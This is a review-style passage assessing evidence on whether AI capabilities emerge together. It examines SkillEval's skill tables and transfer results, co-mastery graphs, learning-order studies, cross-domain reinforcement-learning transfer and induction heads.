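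Three annotators with master's degrees in engineering checked 780 skill-question pairs and accepted 652 (83.6%) by majority vote, so roughly one pair in six looks spurious. They judged only whether each listed skill was necessary, so they couldn't have found missing skills.

The labels also depend on what information the labeller is given. When Arda and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a worked solution as well as the question, the wording of its labels overlapped with the question-only labels by 0.37, on a scale where 1 means identical. Two question-only runs overlapped by 0.73. A second language model compared the labels made with and without solutions and did not clearly favour either set overall, so it is hard to say which is better.

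SkillEval then fits a version of NeuralCDM, the neural skill model for school exercises, which learns from data how skills combine. The main change is to estimate each item's difficulty from the item's text, so that the model can make predictions for new items.

Fixing the skill table in advance makes the estimates much more stable. Across five training runs with different random seeds, the skill estimates had an average correlation of 0.96. IRTNet, a rival method with hundreds of unnamed dimensions, had a correlation of about zero between runs, and 0.10 to 0.43 after the best possible rotation. This stability helps anyone who wants to interpret the skills, but it doesn't show that the table is right, because a wrong table would also stay the same from run to run.

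### Known benchmarks and new ones

| Test (AUC) | SkillEval | IRTNet | One ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| unseen answers to known items | 0.82 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.86 |
| unseen items | 0.72 | 0.75 | – |
| two unseen benchmarks | 0.47 | – | – |

On the easiest test, the best method gives each AI model only one ability score. It does well because it learns each item's difficulty directly from thousands of answers, which also means it can't predict anything about a new item. On unseen items, SkillEval does slightly worse than IRTNet, which can use all its dimensions on every item. Arda and colleagues consider this acceptable in exchange for skills that people can understand, and for many purposes it probably is. But the comparison doesn't include a single-ability method that also estimates difficulty from text, so it doesn't show how much the 100 skills contribute.

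The number of skills made almost no difference to the AUC on unseen items, which stayed between 0.716 and 0.721 with anywhere from 50 to 500 skills. Predicting answers therefore doesn't depend on choosing the right number within this range, but forecasters of co-emergence can't use this kind of predictive accuracy to decide how finely to divide the skills.

Some individual items behave as a skill model would predict. One held-out problem about trading books needs two skills, tracking events and tracking objects. AI models with neither skill solved it 10% of the time, those with only one solved it 33% or 22% of the time, depending on which, and those with both solved it 74% of the time. If each skill had simply added its separate effect to the log-odds, models with both would have reached about 56%, so the skills seem to work jointly. But on an IFEval item with two listed skills, models with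 only the word-count skill were right 97% of the time, and models with both were right 93% of the time. These two examples can't show how often each pattern occurs.

For the harder test, Arda and colleagues withheld all of MuSR and IFEval and fitted SkillEval to the other three benchmarks. The AUC on the 1,292 withheld questions was 0.469, slightly worse than chance. SkillEval's estimates of which new questions were hard were probably wrong, because a correct ranking of the AI models by strength, even with no information about the questions, should have given a pooled AUC above 0.5.

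Arda and colleagues also used SkillEval to pick, for each question, the AI model most likely to answer it correctly. On IFEval, the chosen model was right 41% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. Always using the strongest model would have been right 73% of the time, so a forecaster would have done far better by ignoring skills and relying on overall strength. On MuSR, SkillEval's choices were right 47.0% of the time, compared with 46.7% for the strongest model. That difference is about two questions in 756, which is little evidence that the skills helped, though they describe the result as intact transfer.

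Missing skills explain only part of the failure. Fourteen of the 62 skills listed for IFEval had no items in the training data, but 77% of IFEval items needed none of those fourteen. A more likely problem is that most items for a skill that nominally spans several benchmarks come from just one. In the four clusters that Arda and colleagues describe in detail, between 91% and 99% of the items belong to a single benchmark. Only four "word count constraints" items come from outside IFEval, which is too few to estimate that skill reliably.

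Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, found a similar weakness with a model that has several unnamed abilities and no skill table. They fitted it to one of 11 kinds of question and tested it on the others. In some cases it ranked AI models fairly well on a single new question, but its AUC was much closer to 0.5 when it predicted which questions a single AI model would get right. Even that figure may overstate its accuracy, because they reported the 90th percentile of each set of results, so nine in ten AI models scored no better. Estimates of an AI model's strength seem to carry over to new kinds of question better than estimates of what makes a question hard.

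### How much the skill profiles add

SkillEval's profiles contain little information about which questions a particular AI model will get right. Arda and colleagues fitted the method to 3,048 AI models and then tested it on 200 others. With no answers from a new model, SkillEval assigned it the average profile and ranked the held-out questions with an AUC of 0.68. With 7,618 answers from the model, the AUC was 0.69. Almost all of the method's ability to rank questions therefore came from differences in how hard the questions are for AI models in general.

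The answers helped more with overall scores. The average error in predicted benchmark scores fell from 9.5 percentage points with no answers to 4.2 with all of them. Twenty well-chosen answers reduced it to 6.1 points, about as much as 100 random ones. This helps test new models with fewer questions, but predicting a model's score on a known benchmark is very different from forecasting a new capability.

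The evidence for the profiles is somewhat stronger when they are used to choose a model for each question. On unseen items from known benchmarks, the models SkillEval chose were right 65.7% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the strongest model. More than half of that gain came from MATH, where simply choosing a model that is good at mathematics would help.

Arda and colleagues tested more directly whether the estimate for a skill predicts accuracy on that skill's held-out items after accounting for coarser scores. They used partial correlations, which remove the part of a relationship that other variables can explain. They also tried random skill labels, keeping each item within its benchmark.

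| Scores taken into account | Average partial correlation | With random skill labels |
|---|---|---|
| overall accuracy | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| accuracy on each of the five benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
| accuracy on each of 38 subtasks | 0.02 | – |

Random labels do more than half as well in the first row, which makes that result less encouraging. The second row is better evidence that the profiles contain information beyond a model's five benchmark scores, because random labels don't help at all there. But the third row suggests that nearly all of this information was already in the scores for the benchmarks' own subdivisions, such as geometry within MATH.

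The skills may still be real. A subtask can be a good stand-in for a skill, and GPT-4o-mini saw the name of each item's subtask when it labelled the item, which probably made the skill labels match the subtasks more closely. The calculation also covers only the 41 skills with at least ten held-out items. But a skill that coincides with one subtask can't link that subtask to any other, which makes it less useful for forecasting.

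### Which skills occur in the same models

Arda and colleagues also looked for skills that AI models master together (co-mastery). They count an AI model as having mastered a skill if SkillEval predicts that it will get more than half of that skill's items right. By this standard, 55 AI models have mastered the combinatorics of dice rolls and 167 have mastered divisibility rules for factorials. Fifty-two have mastered both, which is 95% of the models with the dice skill but only 31% of those with the divisibility skill.

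Two skills count as linked when these percentages differ by more than 30 points and the odds ratio is above 10. The odds ratio compares the odds of having one skill among models that have the other with the odds among models that don't. For dice and divisibility, it is about 470. This rule gives 1,031 links across all pairs. Some are redundant because the two skills are already connected through one other skill. Removing these leaves 304 links, which connect 86 of the 100 skills.

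A shuffle test checked whether the links were due to chance. It randomly reassigned which AI models had each skill, keeping the number of models with that skill the same. None of 200 shuffles produced more than 51 links. This rules out the independence baseline but not a general factor, because shuffling also removes any differences in the models' overall strength. Suppose a single ability determined everything and dice problems were harder than divisibility problems. All 55 models with the dice skill would then be among the 167 with the divisibility skill. That means 100% of the models with the dice skill would have the divisibility skill, and 33% of those with the divisibility skill would have the dice skill. The actual figures are close to this, at 95% and 31%. A more informative test would shuffle skills only among AI models with similar overall accuracy.

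A second check has a similar problem. Arda and colleagues rebuilt the graph by counting correct answers instead of using SkillEval's predictions. Of the 984 pairs of skills that both graphs put in order, 983 had the same order in each. But links are drawn only from more common skills to rarer ones, so this mostly confirms that both methods identify the same skills as rare.

Individual links depend on both the mastery cut-off and the model family. Only 29 direct links appeared in all three graphs when the cut-off was changed from 50% to 40% or 60%. For pairs of families among Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and Phi, the Jaccard index, which is the number of links found in both families divided by the number found in at least one, ranged from 0.09 to 0.31. If two families had 100 links each, they would share only about 17 to 47 of them. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since a pair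 of skills just above the cut-off in one family can easily fall just below it in another. Even so, someone who learned the links from Llama models couldn't rely on them for Qwen.

Even a perfectly reliable co-mastery graph wouldn't forecast which skills emerge together, because finished models don't show when they gained each skill. The link rule even favours the wrong pairs, because it requires a gap of at least 30 points between the percentages in the two directions, and skills that always arrive together would have high percentages in both. In the dice example, 115 AI models have the divisibility skill without the dice skill, which is evidence against the two arriving together. The links also don't show that models learn the more common skill first, which is a separate question about prerequisites.

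Arda and colleagues compared 81 models before and after instruction tuning, which is the closest they come to observing skills change together. Fourteen skills changed by a statistically significant amount. Eleven of them improved, and most of those involved following instructions. One would expect this if the same training improves related skills at once. But they compared average skill levels at two points, so the results don't show whether the skills passed a threshold at the same time in any one model.

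### Why other studies report better transfer

Two other studies from 2026 look much more encouraging than SkillEval. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used 35 mathematical skills to diagnose 41 AI models, and reports AUCs of 0.77 to 0.86 when predicting results on one benchmark from another. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) collected the WILD dataset, which covers 65 AI models and 163 tasks, and predicted scores on 112 held-out tasks to within 7 percentage points on average. Differences between these tests and SkillEval's explain much of the gap in results.

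| Study | What was new | What the method already knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arda and colleagues | two benchmarks of different kinds | the same AI models' answers to three other benchmarks | AUC 0.47 |
| Zhang, Gong and colleagues | another mathematics benchmark | the same AI models' answers to a similar benchmark | AUC 0.77–0.86 |
| Krumdick and colleagues | ten AI models | 55 other AI models' answers to the same tasks | average error under 7 points |

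Zhang, Gong and colleagues tested transfer only between three mathematics benchmarks, two of which are MMLU's mathematics questions and a harder version of them. A skill such as differential calculus means much the same thing in each. They also report results for physics, chemistry and computer science but built a separate skill table for each subject, so these results don't test whether skills carry over from one subject to another.

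Their baselines are too weak to show what the skills contribute. They computed the AUC separately for each AI model and assumed that all unseen items were equally difficult. A one-ability model then predicts that an AI model has the same chance of answering every item correctly, so its AUC is always 0.5. The 35-skill model can beat this just by learning that calculus questions are harder than arithmetic questions for all AI models. A fairer baseline would give every AI model the same average profile. In SkillEval, that baseline scored 0.68, only 0.01 below the full method.

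The skill table also has odd gaps. "Procedure execution", defined as carrying out computational steps accurately, isn't listed for any of the 2,599 mathematics questions. The skill estimates from different benchmarks agree fairly well, with a median correlation of 0.66, but overall strength could produce most of this agreement. The 41 models range from one with half a billion parameters to OpenAI's o3. In Epoch AI's data, the rankings of AI models on whole benchmarks in the same category have a median correlation of 0.79.

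Krumdick and colleagues used the word "held-out" in a narrower sense. In each of 20 random splits, they fitted their model to every answer from 55 AI models on all the tasks, including those they later called held-out. They then used the remaining ten AI models' answers to a few items from other tasks to predict those models' scores on the held-out tasks. The fitted model therefore already included estimates of how hard each held-out item was and which abilities it drew on. This is a good test of whether a few answers are enough to predict a new model's scores on existing benchmarks. SkillEval's transfer test was harder because it couldn't use any AI model's answers to estimate how difficult the new items were.

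The new AI models weren't very different from those used for fitting, either. Seventeen of the 65 are Qwen models, so any split that tests ten models leaves at least seven Qwen models for fitting. But WILD is more varied than most collections. Krumdick and colleagues point out that most of the thousands of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard derive from a small number of base models. That probably makes it easier to predict results for a randomly withheld model on the leaderboard.

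WILD provides good evidence that AI models differ in more than overall strength. With 16 items from each new model, a version with one ability and a version with several predicted about equally well overall, although the version with several greatly improved predictions for Qwen2-Math-7B, a specialised mathematics model that was the hardest to predict. With 128 items spread over 16 tasks, the version with several abilities had a lower error on every task, and the difference was largest on mathematics. However, the extra abilities have no names and no skill table defines them, so these results don't identify the skills involved.

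An average error of 7 points can also put a forecast on the wrong side of a threshold. If the predicted score is 55%, the threshold is 50% and the errors follow a normal distribution, the measured score will fall below the threshold about 28% of the time. Part of the error is measurement noise, since each score comes from only 128 items. A joint forecast also requires knowing whether a model that does better than predicted on one task tends to do so on the other, which Krumdick and colleagues don't report.

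Graded scales of demand may carry over to new tasks better than yes-or-no skill lists. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* reports an AUC of 0.81 on tasks withheld from fitting, using ADeLe's scales. An improvement is plausible because the ratings indicate how demanding a new item is before any AI model has answered it, whereas SkillEval has to learn how text relates to difficulty from the benchmarks used to fit it. But the two results aren't directly comparable, since the items and AI models differ, and a withheld task can closely resemble one used for fitting. Accuracy still declined on unfamiliar tasks, which the paper attributes to training data that don't cover the full range of demands.

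### New families on familiar tests

Skill models predict a new model family's results fairly well if other families have already answered the items. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) withheld all 321 models in the Mixtral family and estimated item difficulties from 3,296 others. The average error in predicted accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions, rose only from about 3.3 percentage points to 4.5. It rose by the same amount in a test that calibrated the items on models released before May 2024 and checked the predictions on later ones. Errors in estimates of the later models' underlying ability also rose, by about 40% to 50%.

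Predicting unseen results doesn't require a skill table. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) selected a tenth of the items in six datasets and predicted full scores from them. For withheld families, the best method's predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual ranking. If a skill model only matches such results on familiar tests, that isn't yet evidence that its skills are useful.

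Failures can also be hard to notice. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) calibrated items on 14 models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, then tested them on a Mixtral model, a Qwen model and Amazon's Nova. Item difficulty mostly carried over. A fixed selection of items ranked the three new models perfectly on five measures, but in roughly reverse order on two measures of truthfulness, with no sign of a problem. Three models are too few to say how often this happens. Choosing each item based on a model's earlier answers largely avoided the problem, but that is possible only once the model exists.

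SkillEval, the 35-skill study and WILD never withheld a model family and a benchmark together, so their results can't show how accurately a skill model would forecast a new family's performance on a new kind of task.

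## Whether models learn skills in a predictable order

Under DINA, a forecaster who knows which skill models usually learn last also knows which tasks they can't reliably solve until they learn it. This helps only if different models learn skills in much the same order.

A stable order doesn't show that one skill depends on another. Children usually learn to walk before they learn to read, but a child who can't walk can still learn to read. If developers change their training data, the order could reverse unless the first skill is a prerequisite for the second.

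### The same order in different models

The most direct evidence comes from *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, which followed 91 tasks through the training of ten open models, using about 20 checkpoints of each. The models come from four families and have between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. Fifty-three of the tasks are simple, such as putting a verb into its *-ing* form or naming a country's capital. The other 38 are composites, most of which chain simple tasks together. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" combines the *-ing* form with conversion to uppercase.

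A skill counted as emerged once a model reached 80% accuracy on it. By this measure, the rank correlation between the orders in which two models learned the skills averaged 0.81 over the 45 pairs of models, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. Copying came first, followed by simple string operations, finding facts in a passage and working out what a pronoun refers to. Logic and simple world knowledge came next, and multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning came last. The lowest correlation, 0.64, was between the largest OLMo-2 model and the smallest Pythia model. Amber and Crystal, which were trained on very different mixtures of prose and code, had a correlation of 0.87.

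A correlation of 0.81 means that any two tasks will emerge in the same order in two different models roughly four times out of five. That rate is higher for tasks that emerge far apart and lower for neighbouring tasks, so the order predicts which tasks are years away better than it predicts which will come next.

The figure may also overstate the agreement between models, because Liu and colleagues tie all the tasks a model never learned for last place. Two models that fail the same tasks are therefore counted as agreeing on their order, although neither has shown in what order it would learn them. A single general ability would also produce a stable order, because every model would pass the easy tasks first. The result supports using the order in a forecast, but it doesn't favour a skill table over the general-factor baseline.

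The composites provide a more specific test, because Liu and colleagues knew which components they had built into each one. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite emerged no earlier than either of its two components, as expected. In 19 it emerged before one of them (a weak inversion), and in 3 before both (a strong inversion). If the order were random, the composite would come last in only about 25 of 76 cases. But ties count as fitting the expected order, and composites are generally harder than simple tasks. A more informative test would check whether composites also tend to emerge after simple tasks that they don't contain but that are as hard as their components.

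All three strong inversions involve giving a first letter. The simple version can ask for the first letter of a whole sentence, while the composites ask for the first letter of a single word, so the supposed component may be harder than the step the composite needs. Other composites have shortcuts. One asks for the last letter of a reversed word, which is the first letter of the original. A model could learn that task without learning to reverse words, in which case the task's place in the order wouldn't be evidence about prerequisites.

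The order is much less consistent between models under relative thresholds. Over 36 pairs of models, the average correlation was 0.86 with a fixed threshold of 50% accuracy and 0.53 with a threshold of half the model's best score. For the largest OLMo-2 model and the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, it fell from 0.72 to 0.09. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to weak models that reach half of a very low best score early in training. Fewer ties may also contribute, since tasks that never reach the fixed threshold tie for last place, while almost every task reaches a relative one.

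### Predicting the curve of a task nobody tested

Liu and colleagues also asked whether a model's internal representations reveal which tasks it will learn at similar times. They gave a model several prompts for a task, kept the ones it answered correctly, and averaged its internal activations just before the answer. This produces a list of numbers for each task, called a function vector. They then held out one composite task $c$ and estimated its accuracy at each point $t$ in training from the other tasks:

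$$\hat a_c(t)=\sum_j w_{cj}\,a_j(t)$$

Here $a_j(t)$ is the accuracy on task $j$ at that point. The weight $w_{cj}$ depends on how close the tasks' function vectors are and stays the same throughout training.

Across nine models, the average R² for 26 held-out composites was between 0.68 and 0.84, and the average error was between 7 and 20 percentage points. On one 7-billion-parameter model, the prediction's R² was 0.99 for translating French into capitalised English but 0.51 for translating English into capitalised French.

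When Liu and colleagues used only simple tasks, the average prediction error rose from about 11 points to 24, but the average R² fell only from 0.75 to 0.69. They calculated R² as a squared correlation, which measures whether the predicted curve has the right shape, not whether it is too high or too low. So predictions from simple tasks still showed roughly when performance would rise, but not how far. An error of 24 points could easily put a forecast on the wrong side of a 50% threshold.

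The paper attributes the larger errors to a "composition bottleneck", meaning that composite tasks share something that their components lack. That may be right, but there are two simpler explanations. First, if a model gets each of two steps right 80% of the time, it gets both right about 64% of the time, and a weighted sum of the two accuracy curves can't match their product at every point. Second, the full set of tasks contains near-duplicates, which could make the held-out task easier to predict. For example, when the held-out task is translating French into capitalised English, the other tasks include translating French into lower-case English.

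This isn't yet a method for forecasting. A function vector requires correct answers, so a model that can't do a task at all doesn't have one for it. Each prediction also uses the other tasks' accuracy at the same moment in training, so it can fill in a missing curve but not predict future accuracy. To forecast, someone would have to use vectors from an existing model to predict when a new model will learn the task.

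### School mathematics

Finished models look much less orderly. Cui, Do and Sachan (2026), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, used 4,118 school mathematics questions to study eight language models and 18,066 students. They applied knowledge space theory, which describes the sets of problems a learner can have mastered. GPT-4.1-mini matched each question to concepts in New York State's mathematics standards, which also list which concepts are prerequisites for others. Question A counts as a prerequisite of question B if every concept in A is a prerequisite of some concept in B.

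When students answered a question correctly, they had also answered all of its prerequisite questions correctly 73% of the time. For the best model, a Qwen3 model with 80 billion parameters, the figure was 48%, even though the model got 92.5% of all questions right and the students only 79.6%. The figure was 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 28% for GPT-4.1-mini.

These percentages make the models look worse than they are. A question has 16.4 prerequisites on average, and a single wrong answer among them counts as a failure. A model that had mastered everything but slipped at random on 4.5% of questions would get all of 16 prerequisites right only about 48% of the time, which is the best model's score. When Cui and colleagues restricted the analysis to questions whose labels they had checked by hand, the average number of prerequisites fell to 7.7, and the scores rose to 56% for the best model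 and 82% for students.

Slips alone don't explain why students did better despite their lower accuracy. Part of the reason may be that the students' answers come from practice records. If each student attempted only some of the questions and the score ignores the rest, students had fewer chances to fail. In a sample of 400 labels, 79% were confirmed as correct, but the same labels apply to both groups, so label errors probably don't explain a gap of about 25 points.

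Cui and colleagues also tested whether stronger models know everything that weaker ones know. They measured overlap on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 means the stronger model gets every question right that the weaker one does. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.38. The slightly stronger model correctly answered about 91% of the questions the other got right, compared with 85% expected by chance. For groups of weak, average and strong students, the overlap in correct answers was almost complete.

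That comparison isn't quite fair to the models either. A group of students counts as knowing the answer to a question if more than half of its members get it right, and averaging over thousands of students removes most individual slips and gaps, but each model is scored individually. Comparing single students with single models, or averaging many attempts by each model, would show how much of the difference is real.

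In another experiment, Cui and colleagues put three solved prerequisite questions in the prompt. This changed the accuracy of three Qwen models by between −0.6 and +0.7 points, while solved questions on the same skill or with similar wording helped more. They conclude that models rely on matching patterns more than on prerequisite knowledge. The small effect of the prerequisite questions is unsurprising, since the models already answer most prerequisites correctly and can't learn what they already know from examples.

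The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. Liu and colleagues used accuracy on a set of items, often more than 150, to determine when a model learned each task, so a few odd failures hardly matter. Cui and colleagues looked at single answers to single questions, where every error counts. Liu and colleagues also tracked models during training, while Cui and colleagues tested only trained models, which can have gaps whatever order they learned in.

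Some prerequisites are also stricter than others. A model can't reliably produce "RUNNING" without in some sense producing "running" and capitalising it, whereas the order of topics in a school curriculum partly reflects what is convenient to teach to children. A language model is trained on fractions and equations over the same period, in whatever proportion the internet contains them. A forecaster can therefore put some trust in the order in which earlier models learned broad tasks, but should be wary of assuming that models will learn skills in the order of a syllabus.

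### Training one skill and measuring others

To test whether one skill depends on another or is just learned after it, researchers train a model on only one of the two and check whether its performance on the other changes. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a definition, in which skill A is a prerequisite of skill B if a model needs no more data to learn B from an equal mixture of A and B than from B alone.

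In one experiment, a small model had to work out the third value in a chain of statements such as "b is the opposite of y". It reached the same loss in 36% fewer training steps when one-third of the examples asked for the first value and another third asked for the second. In another experiment, a model learned to write questions in Spanish slightly better (4% lower loss) when Spanish question answering and English tasks made up three-quarters of its training data.

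This kind of prerequisite is weaker than the kind DINA assumes, because it speeds up learning B but a model can still learn B without it. B also needn't logically depend on it. For example, models learned the last digit of a sum in 32% fewer steps when they also practised the tens digit, which isn't needed to work out the last digit.

The number of links depends heavily on how researchers define the skills. Chen and colleagues found 97% of the possible links when they treated types of instruction as skills, but 4% when they treated sources of legal text as skills. A forecaster would conclude from the first result that nearly everything emerges together, and from the second that almost nothing does. Chen and colleagues also tried to recover the known skills in the chain problem automatically. Grouping examples by text embeddings was at most 39% accurate, while grouping them by how their losses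 changed during ten training runs was 61% accurate. This is a reason to build skill tables from learning curves, where checkpoints exist, rather than from the wording of questions.

Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, intervened before a model had seen any ordinary text. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on formal logical derivations, reset the parts tied to its vocabulary, and then trained it on about 100 billion tokens of web text. On 17 of Liu and colleagues' tasks, its average accuracy reached 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than a model that had skipped the logic. It finished at 87.4%, against 77.3% for the other model. (The other model must have slipped back below 80%, so the figure of 36 billion depends on a noisy curve.)

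Starting with sorting and set operations instead gave no benefit, at 76.8%, so the content of the early training seems to matter. The gains were clearest in word forms, reading comprehension and composite tasks. One intervention led models to learn several tasks earlier, as we would expect if the tasks relied on a shared skill, though the experiment doesn't identify that skill. The models predicted ordinary text about equally well, so someone tracking only the loss would have missed the effect.

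### Does training in mathematics or code help elsewhere?

Most recent interventions use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes answers that pass a check more likely. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on one of four subjects at a time and tested it on all four. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

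| Training subject | Mathematics (MATH500) | Science (GPQA) | Logic (who is lying?) | Other puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Mathematics improved regardless of what the model practised, while logic and puzzles each improved much more when the model trained on them. If a skill counts as having emerged once its score reaches 50%, mathematics emerged in all four runs, because it started at around 40%. Logic emerged only in the run where the model trained on it. Someone who saw only that run would have seen the two skills emerge together and might have inferred a special link between them. The other three runs show that mathematics would have crossed the threshold anyway.

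In the science column, the model started at 8% to 11% on GPQA, although guessing among the four options should give 25%. It was probably failing to give answers in the expected form, like the low-scoring models in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. After training on mathematics or logic it still scored below 25%, so its gains on GPQA needn't involve any science or reasoning.

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes models that practised finding counterexamples to mathematical statements. Their accuracy rose from 13% to 65% on MATH-500, but only from 83% to 88% on GSM8K. The GSM8K gain is the more believable estimate of transfer because the starting model already formatted its answers properly on that benchmark, although it also had less room to improve.

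In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern across six subjects in larger models (7 and 32 billion parameters). Models improved at mathematics, code and science when trained on other subjects. To improve at logic, predicting what a program does, and reading tables, they mostly needed training on those subjects. The researchers suggest that models had already seen a lot of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, so almost any practice brings out what they know, whereas the other subjects require them to learn something new. Training on other subjects also helped less on harder tests, even within mathematics and code.

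If that is right, the easy gains are weak evidence about the capabilities forecasters care about most, the ones models don't have yet. *REASONING GYM* (2025) gives another reason for caution. It reports that models that practised games improved by 21.8% on algebra although they did poorly on the games. It's hard to see how they could have transferred a skill they had barely learned, so they may have picked up a general habit, such as checking whether an answer meets all the conditions.

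Studies disagree about whether mathematics and coding improve together, though one might expect these two skills to be the most closely linked. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning raised its score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, from 29.7% to 40.6%. Training the model to imitate worked solutions to the same problems instead lowered its coding score from 29.7% to 21.9%. This method also lowered its score for following instructions from 69% to 42%, while reinforcement learning left that score at 70%. Whether training on mathematics improved or worsened the model's coding therefore depended on the training method.

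In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 publicly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, the models gained 2.9 points in the subjects they had trained on and lost 3.2 points elsewhere. Results outside the training subjects ranged from a gain of 24 points to a loss of 28. In a controlled experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training on mathematics improved performance on code but reduced it on a group of tests that included law, medicine and finance. The gap between trained and untrained subjects widened as training went on, then levelled off.

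*Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that mathematics training helped with puzzles but often made coding worse. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) compares the directions in which training on different subjects changes a model's parameters, and finds mathematics and code more opposed than any other pair. It attributes this to Qwen3 models having already learned so much of both. Whether two capabilities help each other therefore seems to depend on what the model already knows, so a link measured in one generation of models may not hold in the next.

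Some links between skills do look specific. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes models trained in six social situations, two of which involve haggling over a price. Training on one haggling task raised the score on the other from 0.17 to 0.49, and training on the second raised the score on the first from 0.32 to 0.50. Yet one of these models did very well on its own task and was on average no better at the other five. A general improvement would have spread more evenly, so this uneven pattern is the one to look for when testing whether two tasks share a skill.

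Transfer between skills can also be stronger in one direction than the other. In *Gym-V* (2026), which covers visual tasks, training on logic tasks raised cognition scores by 11.0 points, while training on cognition tasks raised logic scores by 5.8. *Gym-V* treats this as a sign that some skills are prerequisites for others, but it could just as well mean that the logic data were better or that the cognition tests had more room for improvement.

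Models can also lose skills as they train. Yang and colleagues trained a model on science until it scored 38.3% on GPQA, then trained it on mathematics, and its score fell to 25.4%, about the level of guessing. When they trained on mathematics first and science second, the final score was 40.8%. Under the simple forecasting model, an AI model keeps every skill it gains. But in runs like the first one, two capabilities may never be present at the same time, even if each emerges at some point.

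### Having the parts without the whole

Knowing exactly which component skills a composite task requires may not be enough to predict when models will learn it. He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, using operations on data structures, such as inserting a number into a list. They trained one group of models on single operations and another on sequences in which each operation starts from the result of the previous one.

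Training on single operations often improved performance on them but did little for sequences, while training on sequences improved both. The difference was greatest on a task in which the model works through several branches and then merges the results. All the models were nearly perfect on the individual steps, but the accuracy of those trained only on the steps soon fell to almost zero as the whole task got longer.

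Some of this is because each added step in a long task is another chance to fail. According to He and colleagues, sequences also lead to intermediate states that never appear in single-step training. They also found that single-step training helped little when a sequence switched between inserting and deleting, which suggests that models need separate training in moving from one skill to another.

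The remedy might be to add "combining steps" to the skill table as a further skill that composite tasks require. If models usually acquire it after the components, many composites with quite different components would emerge together when it arrives, and a forecaster who tracked only the components would expect them too early. But the experiments don't show that combining steps is a single skill. Merging branches was much harder than following a chain, so a model may have to learn different ways of combining steps at different times. A pilot study by He and colleagues of models calling software tools found preliminary signs of the same asymmetry outside data structures.

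## Whether capabilities jump at the same point in training

Models tend to learn simple tasks in a similar order, but this doesn't show whether any two tasks emerge at the same moment. If two tasks depend on the same mechanism, performance on both should jump when training produces it. The best-studied candidate for such a mechanism is a small circuit called an induction head.

### A circuit for repeating patterns

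Most language models are transformers, which have layers containing many attention heads. A head gives each earlier token a weight and passes on information from the tokens with high weights. An induction head continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again, the head gives a high weight to "Dursley" and makes it a more likely next word. This usually requires two layers. A head in an earlier layer records the token just before each position, and the induction head uses that record to find the word that followed "Mrs".

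Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 models through training. They scored each attention head on repeated sequences of random tokens to detect induction heads. They also measured learning from context as how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, since a model that uses context well should predict later tokens better. In models with more than one layer, both measures rose abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Learning from context rose from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) to about 0.4 and stayed there. In one-layer models, induction heads never formed and learning from context stayed low.

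Olsson and colleagues tested models on the opening of a Harry Potter book. After the jump, the models were better at completing repeated names such as "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until that point in the text. One new mechanism can therefore raise performance on some items and lower it on others at the same time.

Two curves that rise together could still have separate causes, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. Each position in a text has a key, a list of numbers that a head uses to decide how much weight to give it. They replaced the key $k_j$ at position $j$ with a mixture of that key and the previous one:

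$$\tilde{k}_j=\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+\big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets the number $\alpha$ for each head, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. With this "smeared key", a single layer can find the word that followed an earlier "Mrs". One-layer models with the change learned from context, and deeper models did so earlier in training than they had without it.

Removing induction heads from small attention-only models also eliminated almost all their learning from context. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that removing a head after training shows only that the finished model depends on it. The smeared-key experiment is better evidence about emergence because it changes when the circuit can form.

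The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues had only 15 checkpoints for each of them and didn't remove heads from their full-scale models. They also suggest that the models may be learning something more general at this point, such as how to combine layers, which makes both induction heads and other mechanisms possible. Either explanation would make the two measures rise together, but a general ability to combine layers would probably also help with many tasks that don't involve repetition.

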